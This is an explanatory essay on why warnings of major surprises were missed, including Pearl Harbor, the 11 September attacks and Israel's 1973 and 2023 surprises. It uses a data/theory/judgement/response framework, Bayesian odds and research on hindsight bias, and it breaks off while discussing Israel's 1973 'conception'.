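# Why warnings of major historical and geopolitical surprises were missed: data, theory and judgement

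## What is a missed warning, and how can its cause be identified?

A missed warning is a failure to give timely notice of a harmful or momentous event, or to act on such notice. The best-known cases are military: the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Scholars ask similar questions about the Iranian revolution, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

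According to the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv (INSS, 2025), researchers first attributed surprises to insufficient information, then turned to how people interpret the information they have. The pivotal work was Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which described how analysts failed to tell signals from noise. The cause of a missed warning matters because different causes need different remedies. A government that lacked evidence can recruit agents and buy satellites. More reports will do little for a government that interprets every report according to a mistaken idea of its enemy, and they won't help if a minister believed the warning but put off the decision.

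### Warnings, signals and noise

A warning is a statement, made in time to act, that a harmful or momentous event is likely or possible. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook she first wrote for American intelligence analysts in the early 1970s, Grabo (2002) holds that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows he has been warned. A warning also does not have to be a prediction. Davis (2003), who had worked for or with the CIA since 1956, says its purpose is to limit damage and treats predictive accuracy as secondary.

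Davis also distinguishes strategic warning from tactical warning. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of event has become more likely, well before any sign of a particular incident. Tactical warning is notice of an incident's time, place and form. He gives the example of a householder who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still fit better locks once the neighbourhood becomes a more attractive target. A country can have strategic warning without tactical warning. In 1944 the Germans fully expected an Allied invasion of France, but the landing in Normandy still achieved tactical surprise. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* uses this example to show how hard tactical warning is.

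A signal is evidence that bears on the coming event, and noise is the other information around it. Nothing in a report identifies it as signal or noise. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recalls a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of impending war. After more than ninety minutes, they disagreed more than when they began.

### Four kinds of failure

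*What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* (Gomez, 2025) points out that there is no agreed definition of an intelligence failure. The label often covers mistakes that intelligence services did not make, so it is more useful to sort cases by cause.

**Data failure.** The evidence that would have distinguished the event from its alternatives did not exist, or nobody collected it, or it never reached the people judging. On 9 November 1989 an East German official gave muddled answers about border rules at a press conference, crowds went to the Berlin Wall, and the guards let them through. No agency could have collected in advance a remark that the speaker himself had not planned. (That excuses missing the date. Whether specialists should have seen how weak the regime was is another matter.)

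A **theory failure** occurs when people have the evidence but interpret it using a wrong model of how the actor or system works. In September 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis attributes the error to the analysts' "normal theory", their sense of how things usually go, which did not allow enough for a leader with an unusual view of the risks.

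A **judgement failure** occurs when the evidence and model would have supported a better estimate, but people weighed the evidence badly or updated their estimates badly. Gomez's example is the reliance of American and other Western intelligence services on one unreliable Iraqi defector for claims about weapons of mass destruction. In that case the error exaggerated the threat, but weighing evidence badly can also lead people to underestimate one.

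A **response failure** occurs when people who could act receive an adequate warning but do not act. In 1990, a US intelligence estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence. According to Gomez, the estimate had no apparent effect on policy, and officials seemed surprised when the fighting began.

Copple sets out a similar chain, which she takes from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, in which a service may fail to collect the evidence, analysts may misread it, leaders may fail to act, or they may take the wrong action. The chain treats misreading as a single step, so it doesn't separate errors of theory from errors of judgement. The distinction matters because an analyst with the wrong model will go on being wrong however carefully he weighs each report.

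### Where each failure enters the reasoning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, makes the distinctions sharper. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something will happen set against the chance that it will not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. The odds before the evidence normally start from a base rate, which is how often such events occur in comparable cases.

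If an attack begins across a border in one week out of 500, the odds of an attack in a given week are 1 to 499. If the neighbour's army then suddenly cancels leave, and this is five times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, the odds rise to 5 to 499, a probability of 5/504, or about 1%. Each further sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by five, provided that the signs are independent, meaning that one makes another more likely only by making an attack more likely.

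| Evidence | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| One sign | 5 to 499 | 1% |
| Two independent signs | 25 to 499 | 5% |
| Three independent signs | 125 to 499 | 20% |
| One report, repeated three times | 5 to 499 | 1% |

The bottom row can mislead. Three agencies may pass on the same informant's story, in which case the second and third reports add no new evidence. Opinions can also be repeated this way. Bar (2025) writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that before the 1973 war, American intelligence accepted the Israeli view that the Arab armies were only conducting exercises and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation.

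The probability of an attack depends as much on how often attacks began in comparable past cases as on the signs. If attacks began in one week out of 50, the same three signs would imply a probability of about 72%. Two careful analysts can therefore agree on every report but disagree about the danger because they consider different past cases comparable.

In a data failure, the likelihood ratio stays at or near 1. There may be many reports, but each is about as likely in a quiet week as before an attack, so 0.2% remains the right estimate and nobody has reasoned badly.

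In a theory failure, the analyst misjudges the likelihood ratio. An analyst who is sure that the neighbour cancels leave for every autumn exercise will treat a ratio of 5 as a ratio of 1. If he explains away the other two signs in the same way, he will still report a probability of 0.2% when the answer is 20%. In the extreme case, he has not considered the event, so its prior probability is effectively zero and remains zero when multiplied by 125.

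Judgement failures come later, when the analyst combines the evidence. Suppose the analyst starts with a 0.2% chance of attack and accepts that three independent signs are each five times more likely before an attack. The estimate should rise to about 20%, but the analyst raises it only to 1% or 2%, perhaps because 20% sounds alarmist. The opposite mistake is to count one report three times and announce 20% when the evidence supports only 1%.

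In a failure of response, a sound estimate reaches the government, but the government doesn't act on it, for example by calling up reserves. Whether that was foolish depends on how the cost of acting compares with the likely loss. If the estimated probability is 20% and a precaution would prevent the whole loss, the precaution is worth taking on average when it costs less than a fifth of that loss. At 1%, it is worth taking when it costs less than a hundredth, so even a 1% estimate can be an adequate warning of a catastrophe.

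### Three questions for a past case

Officials seldom wrote down probabilities, let alone likelihood ratios, so we cannot work backwards through the arithmetic in a real case. The answers to three questions give much of the same information.

Identifying the cause of a missed warning requires knowing what evidence was available at the time, and to whom. If the people making the estimate never saw the telling evidence, the case is a data failure, even if that evidence was in the government's files.

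If anyone with the same evidence reached the right answer for the right reason, the evidence was good enough and the failure came at a later stage. The reason matters because someone who forecasts war every year will eventually be right by luck. Grabo recalls a colleague saying that analysts who tracked lists of war preparations had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one believed them. If the colleague was right, the warnings in Korea were not missed for lack of data. But an anecdote from a meeting is weak evidence, and Grabo spent her career on that method. The analysts' own reports from 1950, with their reasoning, would settle the question.

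One way to identify the cause of a missed warning is to ask what further evidence would have changed the minds of the people assessing the threat. If they could have named that evidence, such as a photograph or an intercepted order, but it was unavailable, that points to missing data. If they had a harmless explanation ready for any report that might arrive, their theory was at fault. If they already had the evidence they would have asked for, they weighed it badly.

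### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who asks these questions already knows the outcome, and that knowledge distorts the answers because people tend to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. This tendency is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made the idea famous.

He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. He assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that presented a different one of the outcomes as the real one, so three groups were told something false. All the students then used the passage to estimate how probable each outcome had been, and rated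 how much each fact had mattered on a seven-point scale.

In one run, students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff used four events in six runs, which made 24 comparisons. In every comparison, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Measured as a likelihood ratio, the effect of learning an outcome was to roughly double the odds people thought it had beforehand, and the effect was largest for the outcomes that had looked least likely.

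The ratings of the facts are more troubling for anyone who reads old intelligence files, because they show that knowing the outcome can make an ordinary detail look like a signal. The passage included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who weren't told the outcome rated its importance at 4.3, those told of a British victory at 5.8, and those told of a Gurkha victory at 4.1.

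Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing what had happened, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. In a related study, he and a colleague had people estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, then later asked them to recall their estimates. If they believed a result had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

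Some of this could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff allows that a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise his estimate of their chances after they won a fifth. But the students in his experiment had no series of similar wars to learn from, and three quarters of the outcomes he gave them were invented.

The size of the bias remains unsettled. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Only one succeeded, that of Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, which repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and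 colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The gap was only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The other failed attempt also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its null result in almost the same words as Seda's team, so the two may well use the same data.

The bias is probably real, but weaker or less regular than Fischhoff's 24 out of 24 suggests, at least for short passages about events that readers do not care about. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) lists a wide range of real settings where psychologists have found it. It adds that warning people about the bias does not discernibly reduce it, although helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. For a historical case, that means preferring estimates written before the event to later recollections, and reading the misleading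 reports along with those that pointed to the event.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

The second trap is that disasters prompt inquiries and so receive much more attention than quiet years. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, notes that reviews of the CIA's work multiplied from the 1990s, partly because of charges of specific failures.

In the border example, suppose leave is cancelled in half of the weeks before an attack and in a tenth of all other weeks, which gives the ratio of 5. Over 5,000 weeks, nearly a century, there would be ten attacks. An inquiry into those ten would find the sign before five of them and ask how anybody could have overlooked it. It would leave out the 499 weeks when the same sign appeared and no attack followed.

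Selection distorts praise for warnings as well as blame for missing them. In his foreword to Grabo's book, James Williams, a former director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, writes that accurate and timely warning has most often come from a minority viewpoint. That may be true, but it would also appear true if minorities warned of a great many things and people remembered only the correct warnings. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat, 2024) gofurther and claims that every surprise attempted in the twentieth century succeeded. This claim depends on what counts as an attempt, because an attacker who finds the defender alert may call off the operation, and it is unclear whether such cases should be counted.

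Successful warnings are hard to count for the same reason. Davis credits intelligence with helping the United States defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s. Because no war came, an outsider cannot easily tell that success from a false alarm, a warning of an event that does not happen.

To judge forecasters fairly, we need all of their forecasts, including those about events that never occurred, because a single outcome is almost no evidence of how good a forecaster is. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who maintains that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, and asks who can prove him wrong. Since no such war happened, the outcome refutes only an estimate of 100%. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of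 the events he gives a 20% chance should occur.

The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, with zero being perfect. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. When events are rare, a forecaster can score well without ever warning anyone. On the imaginary border, a forecaster who says 0.2% every week is perfectly calibrated over the long run and scores about 0.002. For warning, it matters whether he gives a higher probability in the weeks when the risk is higher. Even a good forecaster will sometimes be surprised, and the political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that failures of warning are inevitable.

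### Surprise within the picture and surprise at the picture

*Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) summarises a distinction between situational and fundamental surprises that the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir drew in a 1983 study of the 1973 war. In a situational surprise, the adversary does something unexpected that still fits the victim's general understanding. A fundamental surprise shows that this understanding was distorted, including the victim's view of its own strength.

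In a situational surprise, analysts had listed the event as possible but given it a low probability, which better signs could have raised. In a fundamental surprise, they had usually either never listed the event or based a whole set of likelihood ratios on one false assumption. Collecting more of the same evidence will not correct either error.

Writers apply the terms differently. Lanir called the 1973 war a fundamental surprise for Israel because it overturned the country's view of itself. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, calls it situational, because Egypt and Syria were the main targets of Israeli intelligence and everyone knew that they might attack one day. He reserves "fundamental" for threats outside a service's field of view, and includes the Iranian revolution among them. Lanir's test is how much the victim had to rethink. Bar's is a better guide to how quickly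 the victim can recover, since a service that already has linguists and sources on an enemy can use them immediately, while one starting from nothing may need years.

### Most cases have several causes

Few real cases fit a single category. Gomez observes that, in decades of case studies, intelligence has rarely been found to be the sole reason for a surprise. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that psychological and organisational failings reinforced each other before the Hamas attack of 2023, and that political leaders' priorities decided which warnings they challenged or ignored.

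The answer can also change with the level of warning. Davis argues that before 11 September 2001 officials received and believed strategic warning of a major attack inside the United States, but did not take measures that matched the threat. That would make it a failure of response, though Davis, as a CIA veteran, has some reason to favour this reading. Bar looks at the form of the attack and finds that American intelligence had not set out to look for the use of hijacked airliners as weapons. Both can be right, so it helps to ask of each cause whether correcting it alone would have changed the result.

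The 1962 estimate on Cuba shows that the causes of a missed warning can be hard to separate. The analysts' model of Soviet behaviour was wrong. They also did not know how badly informed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about the seriousness of American warnings, and knowing this might have corrected their model. But the estimate also advised keeping Cuba under surveillance in case the missiles came after all, and American intelligence later found them there.

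## Was the evidence available before Pearl Harbor and 11 September?

At 7:55 a.m. on 7 December 1941, more than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. In less than two hours they caused 3,435 casualties and sank or badly damaged eight battleships. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), a congressional inquiry that followed seven earlier ones, put Japan's losses at 29 planes, five midget submarines and fewer than 100 men.

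The surprise at Pearl Harbor puzzled Americans because their government had been reading Japan's secret messages. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, American analysts broke the Japanese diplomatic cipher they called Purple in the summer of 1940. By late 1941 they had a good view of Japanese foreign policy, and they also had other evidence.

### What Washington and Hawaii held

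Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii. The table lists the main evidence the United States had before the attack on Pearl Harbor began.

| Evidence | Who saw it | What else it could have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Purple messages between Tokyo and its Washington embassy | A few leaders and intelligence officers in Washington; Kimmel and Short received only scraps | Talks were failing and war would follow in Southeast Asia |
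| Tokyo's request of 24 September that its Honolulu consulate report ships by zone of the harbour | Army and Navy intelligence in Washington, from 9 October | Routine spying, sabotage, or interest in how fast the fleet could sail |
| The Navy's war warning of 27 November | Kimmel and Short, who also had an Army version | An attack on one of the places it named, none of them in Hawaii |
| Orders to Japanese diplomats to destroy codes, early December | Washington and Kimmel | A break in relations, or war elsewhere |
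| Radio silence from Japan's carriers | Navy analysts in Hawaii, the Philippines and Washington | The carriers were in port |
| Instruction to deliver Japan's final note at 1 p.m. in Washington, 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii | Washington, that morning | A landing in Southeast Asia, where it was still night |
| A submarine at the harbour entrance, before 7 a.m. | Navy officers in Hawaii | One more false contact |
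| A large formation on Army radar, from 7:02 a.m. | Two radar operators and a lieutenant | American bombers due from California |

Most of these items were good evidence that war was close, but few helped anyone judge whether Japan would attack Hawaii. The war warning, which OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings* reproduces, told commanders to expect an aggressive move within days. It said Japanese troops and ships seemed ready to land in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. Short told Washington he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there replied that this was not enough.

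The harbour-zone request looks like the exception, because a bomber pilot needs to know which part of the harbour each ship is in, while someone checking only whether a fleet has sailed does not. Washington never passed the request to Kimmel or Short. But Japanese agents were watching other ports too, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009), the Honolulu consulate's reports were no different from those sent from Manila and the Panama Canal. None of the reports mentioned an attack.

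The codebreakers also had a backlog. Between 1 November and 7 December they translated 59% of the Purple messages between Tokyo and Washington, but only 16% of the messages in J-19, the cipher that had carried the harbour-zone request. Some intercepts about Hawaii's defences were still untranslated when Japan attacked.

On the last morning, the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, saw the 1 p.m. instruction and decided to alert Hawaii, but his telegram arrived after the attack. He had avoided the telephone, probably because the Army knew that the Japanese were listening to calls between Honolulu and San Francisco.

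### Buried signals or missing ones?

Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that signals of the attack existed but were scattered among agencies, slowed by bureaucracy, withheld to protect secrecy and lost among reports that suggested a Japanese advance into Southeast Asia or Siberia. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed in "The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor" (1991), arguing that no intercept named the target and that the Navy could not yet read the code that might have revealed it.

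To prove her case, Wohlstetter would need reports that Americans had before the attack and that were much more likely if Japan planned to strike Hawaii than if it planned only to move south. A single message, readable before the attack, that named Pearl Harbor or placed the carriers on their way there would refute Kahn. Nobody has produced one that convinced historians. The Naval Institute's account attributes claims that the U.S. Navy was reading Japan's main naval code to out-of-context quotations and misunderstandings of codebreaking. The Navy had recovered only about 8% of the code's more than 50,000 groups of digits, and got no intelligence from it until early 1942.

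The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wohlstetter is right that there was plenty of evidence that war was coming, and Kahn is right that there was very little evidence of an attack on Hawaii. The reports of a southward advance, which Wohlstetter treats as noise, were also correct, since Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. The mistake was to assume that an offensive in the south made a strike on Hawaii unlikely.

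Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history published by the National Security Agency, argues that the Navy could have had better evidence. It intercepted many Japanese naval messages in the autumn of 1941 but did not translate them until 1945. The messages showed Japan assembling a large carrier force for an objective in the Pacific far from both Indochina and the Philippines. Parker blames the delay on a shortage of codebreakers and linguists and a decision to concentrate on diplomatic traffic. He argues that the Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned those people to the naval code. But the messages never openly mentioned Pearl Harbor, so even a fully staffed team would have had to infer the target, and it is uncertain whether the team could have broken enough of the code in time.

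Japan also supplied false evidence. In March and June 1941 Japanese radio intelligence learned that the British in Hong Kong were tracking Japan's carriers, and the navy prepared a deception. From mid-November American stations picked up about a dozen transmissions that seemed to come from the carriers. Bearings on these signals crossed over Japanese naval bases. The transmissions then stopped, which Kimmel did not find strange. He later testified that on at least eight occasions in the previous six months the Navy had been unsure where the carriers were. A few hours before the attack, naval intelligence in Washington still placed all of the fleet carriers in home waters.

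The deception worked because it agreed with what the Americans already believed. For most of two decades Japan had planned to keep its main fleet near home and wait for the Americans to come west, and American listeners had followed exercises based on that plan since 1927. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto proposed the Hawaii raid in January 1941 and won over the naval staff only after about nine months. American intelligence did not notice the change. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that few governments had ever been more expectant: "We just expected wrong." CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* blames the surprise largely on a faulty stereotype of the enemy.

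Even so, a single report of six carriers north of Oahu would probably have overturned that theory, because no one in Hawaii had a harmless explanation ready for such a sighting. In March 1941 Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger had already written that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without any warning from intelligence. In August Martin added that the defence depended on finding the carriers before they launched their planes. Kimmel nevertheless kept his patrol planes back for the offensive he expected to order once war began. The Japanese had worked out by direction-finding that American reconnaissance planes flew almost entirely to the west and south of the islands, and the carriers came from the north.

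An older essay, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor*, blames the policy of trying to deter Japan with bombers in the Philippines and denies that Washington or the Pacific bases were inattentive. That policy may explain why Japan chose war, but it doesn't explain why the fleet was unready.

### Putting a probability on Oahu

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, used Bayes' rule to try to work out what a careful analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division should have believed during the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They also calculated when the benefits of an alert would outweigh its drawbacks.

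They divided the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance the carriers could cover in a day, and modelled the fleet moving across them in half-day steps. The fleet began at Sasebo in Japan, where American intelligence thought it was on 26 November. It was heading for one of six targets, either quickly or slowly. At each step it was more likely to move to a triangle nearer its target.

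The starting probabilities, which were judgements based on official papers, were 6.2% for Oahu and 55.3% for Manila Bay. After talks broke down and reports came in of two Japanese task forces forming, they rose to 9.5% and 85.5%. The chance that the carriers would attack American forces at one of the two places was therefore about 95%, yet the Navy's analysts kept naming Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies as the likeliest targets. If the inputs to this calculation are roughly right, the analysts updated poorly, even leaving aside the surprise at Hawaii.

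From 27 November the only new evidence was that listening stations heard nothing from the carriers. The authors judged that a working station would hear nothing in a given half-day with probability 0.8 if the carriers were at home or in the open ocean, and 0.5 if they were close to a target. Each silent half-day therefore multiplied the odds that the carriers were in the open ocean rather than near Manila by 1.6. As the silence continued, it became less likely that the carriers were hurrying to Manila, since they should already have arrived, and more likely that they were heading for Oahu.

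A broken receiver is silent every day, so twenty silent half-days cannot be counted as twenty independent pieces of evidence. The model therefore treats the condition of each station as another unknown. One station had a 90% chance of being reliable and the other 70%, which leaves a 3% chance that neither was, in which case the silence carries no information. After every new observation, the model updates the estimated reliability of the source and reweights all its earlier reports. It counts sources that depend on one another as a single source.

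Even so, the model's estimated probability of an attack on Oahu was never high. On 6 December, the day before the attack, it was 2.5% for the next seven days. The estimate for Manila was far higher throughout.

Under the model, an alert for Oahu is still justified on 2 December, when the probability of attack was too small to show on the authors' graph, because they assumed that an alert would do very little harm compared with an unwarned attack. They set the loss from an unwarned attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so a chance of one in 100,000 is enough to justify an alert. They admit that they based these figures on their own "sense of history" and not on any document. By 5 December the estimated chance of an attack within four days was about half a percent, which would justify an alert even if it did up to 500 times as much harm as they assumed. The 5 December result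 is a better argument for an alert than the 2 December one, but a commander who had to send the fleet to sea at every half-percent risk would soon have had no time to train it.

The results depend heavily on the starting probabilities. With Blum and Paté-Cornell's figures, the chance of an attack on Manila by 11 December was 71%, compared with 16% if all the targets had started out equally likely. The fleet's urgency mattered just as much for Oahu. Assuming Oahu was the target, the chance of an attack by 11 December was over 57% if the fleet was hurrying and 3% if it was not. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimate that, with such low starting odds on Oahu, the silence would have had to last much longer than ten days for Oahu to become the leading candidate.

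The exercise also involves some hindsight. The researchers took their list of Japanese objectives from an Army paper of July 1941, which did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because later memos warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which they read as a hint at an attack on the fleet. If they had left Oahu off the list, silence could never have raised its probability above zero. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst cannot use their method to detect when the starting numbers are wrong.

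### What the agencies held before 11 September

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men from al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. HNN's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002) described a row in Congress and the press over whether the government had failed to "connect the dots", and likened it to the controversy after Pearl Harbor. The fullest account is the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan official inquiry. It shows four pieces of evidence, each of which stopped at a different point.

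The CIA had the earliest evidence, which concerned two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 it followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. By March it knew that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the border officials' watchlist until late August 2001, when both were already in the United States. The FBI then opened a search but marked it as routine and gave it to one inexperienced agent. Officials read the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigation too strictly, which kept more experienced agents out of the search.

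An FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, had noticed several suspected extremists training at flight schools. On 10 July 2001 he sent a memo to headquarters and the New York office. He wrote that bin Laden might be sending students to learn to fly, and suggested contacting the schools and checking visas. The managers he addressed it to did not see it before the attacks, and New York took no action. He was worried about a bomb on board an aircraft rather than suicide pilots, and the Commission doubted that acting on the memo would have exposed the plot.

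On 6 August, the CIA gave President George W. Bush a briefing headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but gave no date, target or names, and much of it reviewed older reports. Bush told the Commission that he had found it historical. The Commission found no sign that he and his senior advisers discussed the threat of an attack inside the country again before 11 September.

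Ten days later, immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747. The local FBI office asked headquarters to seek a warrant to search his laptop, but headquarters thought the evidence tying him to a foreign group was too weak. A supervisor in Minneapolis said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and headquarters replied that this was not going to happen. The director of the CIA heard about the arrest in August, but the acting director of the FBI did not hear about it until after the attacks.

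This evidence was better than the evidence about Hawaii in that it concerned particular people whom the authorities could have questioned or looked for. But the people who had the Phoenix memo did not know about Moussaoui's arrest, and those looking for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi did not know about the memo or the arrest.

### Was it a failure of imagination?

The Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The first fits the record badly, although it became famous. SKMurphy recalls that Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with an airliner crashing into the Capitol. In the same year Algerian hijackers seized a French airliner, apparently intending to crash it in Paris, and in 1995 a captured extremist told investigators of an idea to fly a plane into CIA headquarters. The Commission itself lists such cases. American air defence planners had also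 held exercises in which hijackers used an aircraft as a weapon, though they generally assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad.

Quite a few people had imagined the attack, but no agency assigned anyone to work on the idea. The Commission found that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed how a hijacked plane might be used as a weapon, or listed the signs to look for, such as suspects taking flying lessons. An official with such a list who had read the Phoenix memo would have had a reason to call Minneapolis a month later. The Commission recommended making imagination routine, which amounts to better management.

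### What foiled attacks had in common

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compared failures with successes to avoid studying only famous surprises. He found that authorities stopped attacks when they had precise, tactical intelligence about the plot and leaders willing to act on it. Better analysis and more imagination did not distinguish the successes from the failures.

Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. By then the Navy could read enough of the Japanese naval code to work out the target and approximate date, and Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, believed his codebreakers and ambushed the Japanese carriers. Many of the same analysts had served in Hawaii six months earlier, so the change in what they could read supports Kahn's side of the argument, though war had also made commanders much readier to believe them. According to a review from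 Air University Press, Dahl attributes the surprise of 1941 both to a lack of tactical intelligence and to decision makers' poor response to the intelligence they had.

Dahl's comparison has weaknesses. We know about foiled plots mainly because the authorities learned of them in detail, so the recorded successes are bound to include precise intelligence. Plots that their planners dropped after a vague warning may leave no record. Hindsight can also bias judgements of how receptive a leader was. Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel, points out that Dahl left out terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the one on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. He adds that warnings of terrorism in the United States go to law enforcement officials, who build cases for court and tend to set incomplete information aside.

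*Constructing Cassandra*, a review in the CIA's journal, objects to Dahl's willingness to call an event an intelligence failure even when the analysts were right and leaders ignored them. It predicts that this will bring the agencies more blame. The CIA has an obvious interest in the point, but the distinction between analysts being wrong and leaders ignoring them is worth keeping.

### The verdict

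Pearl Harbor was chiefly a data failure. Americans expected war but lacked evidence that Hawaii was a target, partly because Japan hid it and partly because the Navy had too few people working on Japan's naval code. They also had a wrong theory of Japanese strategy, which made the carriers' radio silence look harmless. The response failed too, because the war warning and the study by Martin and Bellinger justified wider air patrols even without that evidence.

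The record on 11 September supports Davis's view that the strategic warning was adequate but the response was not. The failure to find this particular plot was again a failure of data, but this time much of the useful evidence was already in the government's files and did not reach the people who could have put it together. The mistakes over Moussaoui's warrant and the low priority given to the search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi were errors of judgement. Correcting them might have exposed some of the hijackers, but no one can say whether it would have stopped all four planes.

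## Why did Israel discount the evidence in 1973 and 2023?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, on Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement. Israel turned them back in a 19-day war that killed more than 2,600 of its soldiers. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, sent its men through the border fence under a barrage of rockets. Benson (2026), in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, puts the number of attackers at roughly 5,000, including men from the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They killed about 1,200 people and abducted 252.

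Israel had far better evidence of a coming attack in 1973 and 2023 than American commanders had in 1941, when there was little evidence that Japan would strike Hawaii. In 1973 the Israelis could see the enemy armies gathering, and by the time of the 2023 attack their intelligence service had held a copy of the plan for more than a year.

### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, put much of the blame for Israel's failure to anticipate the 1973 war on an assumption that Israelis called "the conception". The assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

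An analyst who accepted both parts needed to watch only Egypt's stock of long-range aircraft and missiles. As long as Egypt lacked them, the analyst would expect neither country to attack, whatever their troops were doing.

The conception began as a reasonable reading of good evidence. In *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993*, the historian Ahron Bregman traces it to documents passed to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, by Ashraf Marwan, an aide to President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor. During 1972, Sadat changed his plan and decided to seize a strip of the Sinai Peninsula under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, then bargain for the rest. This plan did not require bombing Israeli airfields. Israeli military intelligence missed the change. Its director, General Eli Zeira, was still arguing from the conception at a government meeting on 24 April 1973, according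 to Shalom (2024).

That spring Marwan warned that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought it unlikely, but the army's chief of staff, General David Elazar, raised readiness and sped up the formation of new units, which is usually estimated to have cost $10 million or more. No attack came. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat postponed a planned attack or was bluffing. Either way, Zeira's prediction had proved more accurate than Elazar's, so his word carried more weight in the autumn.

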